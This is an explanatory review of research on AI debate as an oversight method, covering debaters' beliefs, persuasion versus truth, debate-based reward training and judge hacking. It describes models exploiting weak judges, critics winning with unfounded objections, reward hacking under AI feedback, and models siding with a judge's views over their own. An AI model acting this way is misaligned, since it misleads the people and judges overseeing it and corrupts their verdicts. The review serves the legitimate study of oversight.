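AI debate relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. But a debater that sincerely believes a wrong answer isn't lying, and may defend it as well as an opponent defends the right one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a model's own opinion matters.

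The researchers treated a model as believing something if it gave the same answer when they repeated and reworded the question. They started with 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions, and kept the 145 on which four models each gave consistent answers. For example, when the choice was between breaking the law and breaking a promise, the models consistently chose to obey the law. The models then debated one another, arguing both for and against their own opinions, with a less capable model as judge.

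All four models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. But when another model compared individual arguments without knowing what the arguing model believed, it rated those that contradicted the arguing model's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. Carro and colleagues suggest that models may argue more elaborately when they defend a view they reject, as people sometimes do when they lie. Judges who reward good writing could therefore favor arguments that the arguing model doesn't believe.

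The judge's opinions could also explain the first result. If the judge tended to share the debaters' opinions, the debaters would win more often when defending their beliefs even if they argued no better. In debates where both sides spoke at the same time, the judge favored the same answer to a given question 84.5% of the time, whichever models were arguing, and the researchers think the judge's opinions played a large part. A judge known to hold the opposite opinions would provide a better test.

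If the effect is real, debate would tend to pass the model's beliefs on to the judge, whether they are true or false. Suppose both debaters are copies of a model that is right about 80% of questions, and the side it believes wins 75% of debates. The copy defending the truth has the advantage when the model is right, but is at a disadvantage when the model is wrong, because it is arguing for an answer it doesn't believe. The judge is right 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the time, compared with 80% if the judge asked the model for its honest opinion and accepted it.

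Debate can do better if the evidence also favors the truth. If the right answer wins 90% of debates when the model believes it and 50% when it doesn't, the judge is right 82% of the time. Whether real debates work this way is unknown, because the questions in this experiment had no agreed right answers.

Carro and colleagues also told models about a judge who disagreed with them, then let the models choose which side to defend. The models often chose the judge's side instead of their own. So letting debaters pick their answers, as in the original debate game, doesn't guarantee that they will argue for what they believe.

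### Persuasion and truth

Persuading someone is a separate skill from being right. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. They assigned each person a side at random and measured how far the person's opinion moved toward the opponent's side. Some opponents received basic facts about the person, including age, education and political affiliation.

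When GPT-4 had these facts about the person it was debating, it was more persuasive than an ordinary human opponent 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, its advantage was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Human opponents were not measurably more persuasive when they had the facts. The researchers assigned sides at random, so GPT-4 didn't need the better case to be persuasive. If two AI debaters had the same information about a judge, their advantages might cancel out, but debate designers have little reason to provide that information.

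The difference between persuasion and truth matters more when debaters are trained. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, propose measuring the quality of a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer. Suppose a debater could give any of 100 false answers, and the judge would see through 95 of them. If the debater picks one at random, the judge catches it 95% of the time. But if training rewards winning, the debater may learn to give only the other five, and the judge will never catch it. This can happen even if the judge's average accuracy with untrained debaters is high.

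The opponent also improves during training and might learn to expose those five answers. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as both debaters became more persuasive, but their debaters only chose among drafts and did not learn from verdicts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, reports that training a language model against its own verdicts, with no opponent, can make its answers more convincing without making them more accurate. Jiang and colleagues developed their cooperative alternative partly because debate also rewards models for persuading the judge.

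### How a debate becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts so that highly rewarded kinds of answer become more likely. A computer can set the reward for a math problem by checking the answer against a key, but most work has no answer key. Brown-Cohen and Kenton's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* gives the example of a coding agent, which should write code that is maintainable and passes tests. Developers can have another AI model judge the work, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The trained model then learns to produce whatever the judge approves of, including wrong answers that the judge mistakes for right ones.

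Debate training adds an opponent that earns a reward by pointing out those mistakes. In an early example from 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained models to debate questions about stories, assigning each debater the wrong answer half the time. Training the models against copies of themselves made the judge more accurate. The experiment left open whether debate training would also improve a model's own answers, which is what developers ultimately want from it.

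Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind, in the paper that Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post describes. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style math problems. In each debate, one copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution, and another, Bob, criticized it. The judge, a weaker model that did not change during training, then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes favored Alice, for example, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The same model learned from both roles. For comparison, they also trained a model without Bob, so the judge saw only the solution.

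Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy on new problems eventually fell, but with a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the answer key. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on the answer key.

The two-point gain is small, but lasting accuracy matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training. The final model also answered new questions better, which makes this some of the best evidence for debate as a training method. But the evidence comes from one kind of problem, and debate training took longer to reach its peak. Mathematics also gives a critic something definite to point to, whereas Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell sound arguments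 from merely plausible ones on subjective questions.

They also found that rewards mattered more than instructions. When they told Alice to give wrong answers, training taught her to ignore the instruction, and her accuracy recovered. When they told Bob to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious objections, training taught him to ignore that too, and he became just as combative as a critic told to make the strongest case against Alice. Developers therefore can't rely on an instruction to be honest if training rewards dishonesty more.

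In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues studied debate as a source of reward labels, the verdicts a model would learn from, but did not train a model on them. In the three pairs of models where a critic helped, the judge's rate of approving wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its rate of rejecting right ones stayed about the same. If 40 of every 100 solutions are wrong, about three or four fewer wrong solutions earn a reward. Elasky and colleagues consider approving a wrong solution the more harmful mistake, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Their critics had not been trained on verdicts, though, and such training might have made them less honest.

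A critic may also help for a simpler reason than the theory of debate suggests, by making the judge harder to exploit rather than by narrowing the dispute to a decisive step. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports an improved version of the 2018 experiment in which debaters showed parts of an image to a classifier. With a fixed judge, accuracy fell under consultancy as the advisers became more capable, but stayed level under debate. Averaging the judge's verdicts over randomly chosen parts of the image did almost as well as debate, so the opponent seems to have helped mainly in this simpler way. When the researchers also trained the judges, debate did about as well as consultancy.

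### Judge hacking

An opponent can expose errors to the judge but also has a reason to exploit the judge. In preliminary trials, Kenton and colleagues did not restrict Bob, the critic, and he soon won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. They then limited his criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, which kept the contest balanced. They write that debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

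Some errors are hard to explain within the 150-word limit, as honest debaters also found with 250 characters in the early OpenAI trials. The right limit may also depend on the models and the subject. Developers in this experiment could use an answer key to check whether a limit was working, but on questions without one, they might not notice that a critic was winning unfairly.

Other researchers have had less success. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. The model solving the problems became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with false objections. Kenton and colleagues note that the solver could already handle most of the problems before training, and they think this is why Wells and colleagues limited how long it could reason. The result shows that debate training can improve answers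 while making the arguments less honest, so a judge who relied on those arguments could still be misled.

Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata argued in 2026 that systematic errors by a judge could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. If a misleading argument has a 20% chance of fooling each judge and the judges err independently, it has about a 10% chance of fooling a majority of three judges and about a 3% chance of fooling a majority of seven. But if all the judges are copies of one model with the same weakness, the chance stays at 20% no matter how many there are.

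Even a diverse jury doesn't reduce the risk by this much if debaters train against it, because they will learn to use whichever arguments fool most of its members. Diversity helps if few such arguments exist. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their 2026 jury experiments did not test this, because their debaters argued for fixed answers and did not search for the judges' weaknesses.

A jury could also give more weight to confident members. In the same experiments, judgments made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgments. Only about 28% of judgments were that confident. But this pattern might not hold once debaters are trained. If confident votes counted for more, training would give dishonest debaters a greater reward for making people confident in a wrong answer.

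### Restraints on human arguers

Scientists who mislead an opponent risk their reputations, because they publish under their own names and other researchers may repeat the experiment. A trained debater's reward depends only on the verdict. Developers could keep a record of each model's past honesty, but this wouldn't help the judge decide between two copies of the same model, since they would share a record. A penalty for proven fabrication would be more useful. The software that verified quotations in the story experiments partly served this purpose, but it could not stop a debater from choosing real quotations that gave a false impression.

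Human opponents also often want to know the answer, even while they hope to be right. Developers could train AI debaters towards a similar goal by rewarding both when the judge reaches the right answer, but the developers would have to know that answer already. Rewarding both debaters for agreeing would be worse, since they could settle on whatever the judge was likely to accept. Kenton and colleagues tried training Bob on problems with known answers, with a reward for convincing the judge of the truth whether Alice was right or wrong. Bob improved slowly. When they instead rewarded Bob for directly classifying Alice's solutions as right or wrong, Bob learned to do it accurately, so Bob could tell whether they were correct but had trouble convincing the judge.

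Someone who loses an argument with a colleague can concede and keep working with them. Bob also conceded often early in training, but he rarely did later because the scoring rewards objections that win even one vote. Suppose Alice is right and would get all eight of the judge's votes if Bob agreed. Bob would earn nothing by agreeing, but 0.125 if an unfounded objection won him one vote. Allowing draws did not solve the problem in preliminary trials, and debate with draws did no better than training without a critic. Barnes and Christiano proposed rules that reward debaters for stating accurate probabilities. Such rules might make conceding worthwhile, but they would have to be tested in training to see whether they still work when the judge makes errors.

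AI debaters have an advantage over people because developers can match a model against an equally able copy. But the contest can still be unequal if one role is easier, as the need to restrict Bob showed. Two copies may also overlook the same mistake, whereas scientists from rival camps usually know different things. And both copies may be far more capable than the judge. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, letting Alice answer Bob's criticism restored accuracy almost to the level the stronger judge had reached without a reply. But even the weakened judge was closely related to the model it was judging, and a person supervising a much more capable system might make mistakes that another round of argument would not correct.
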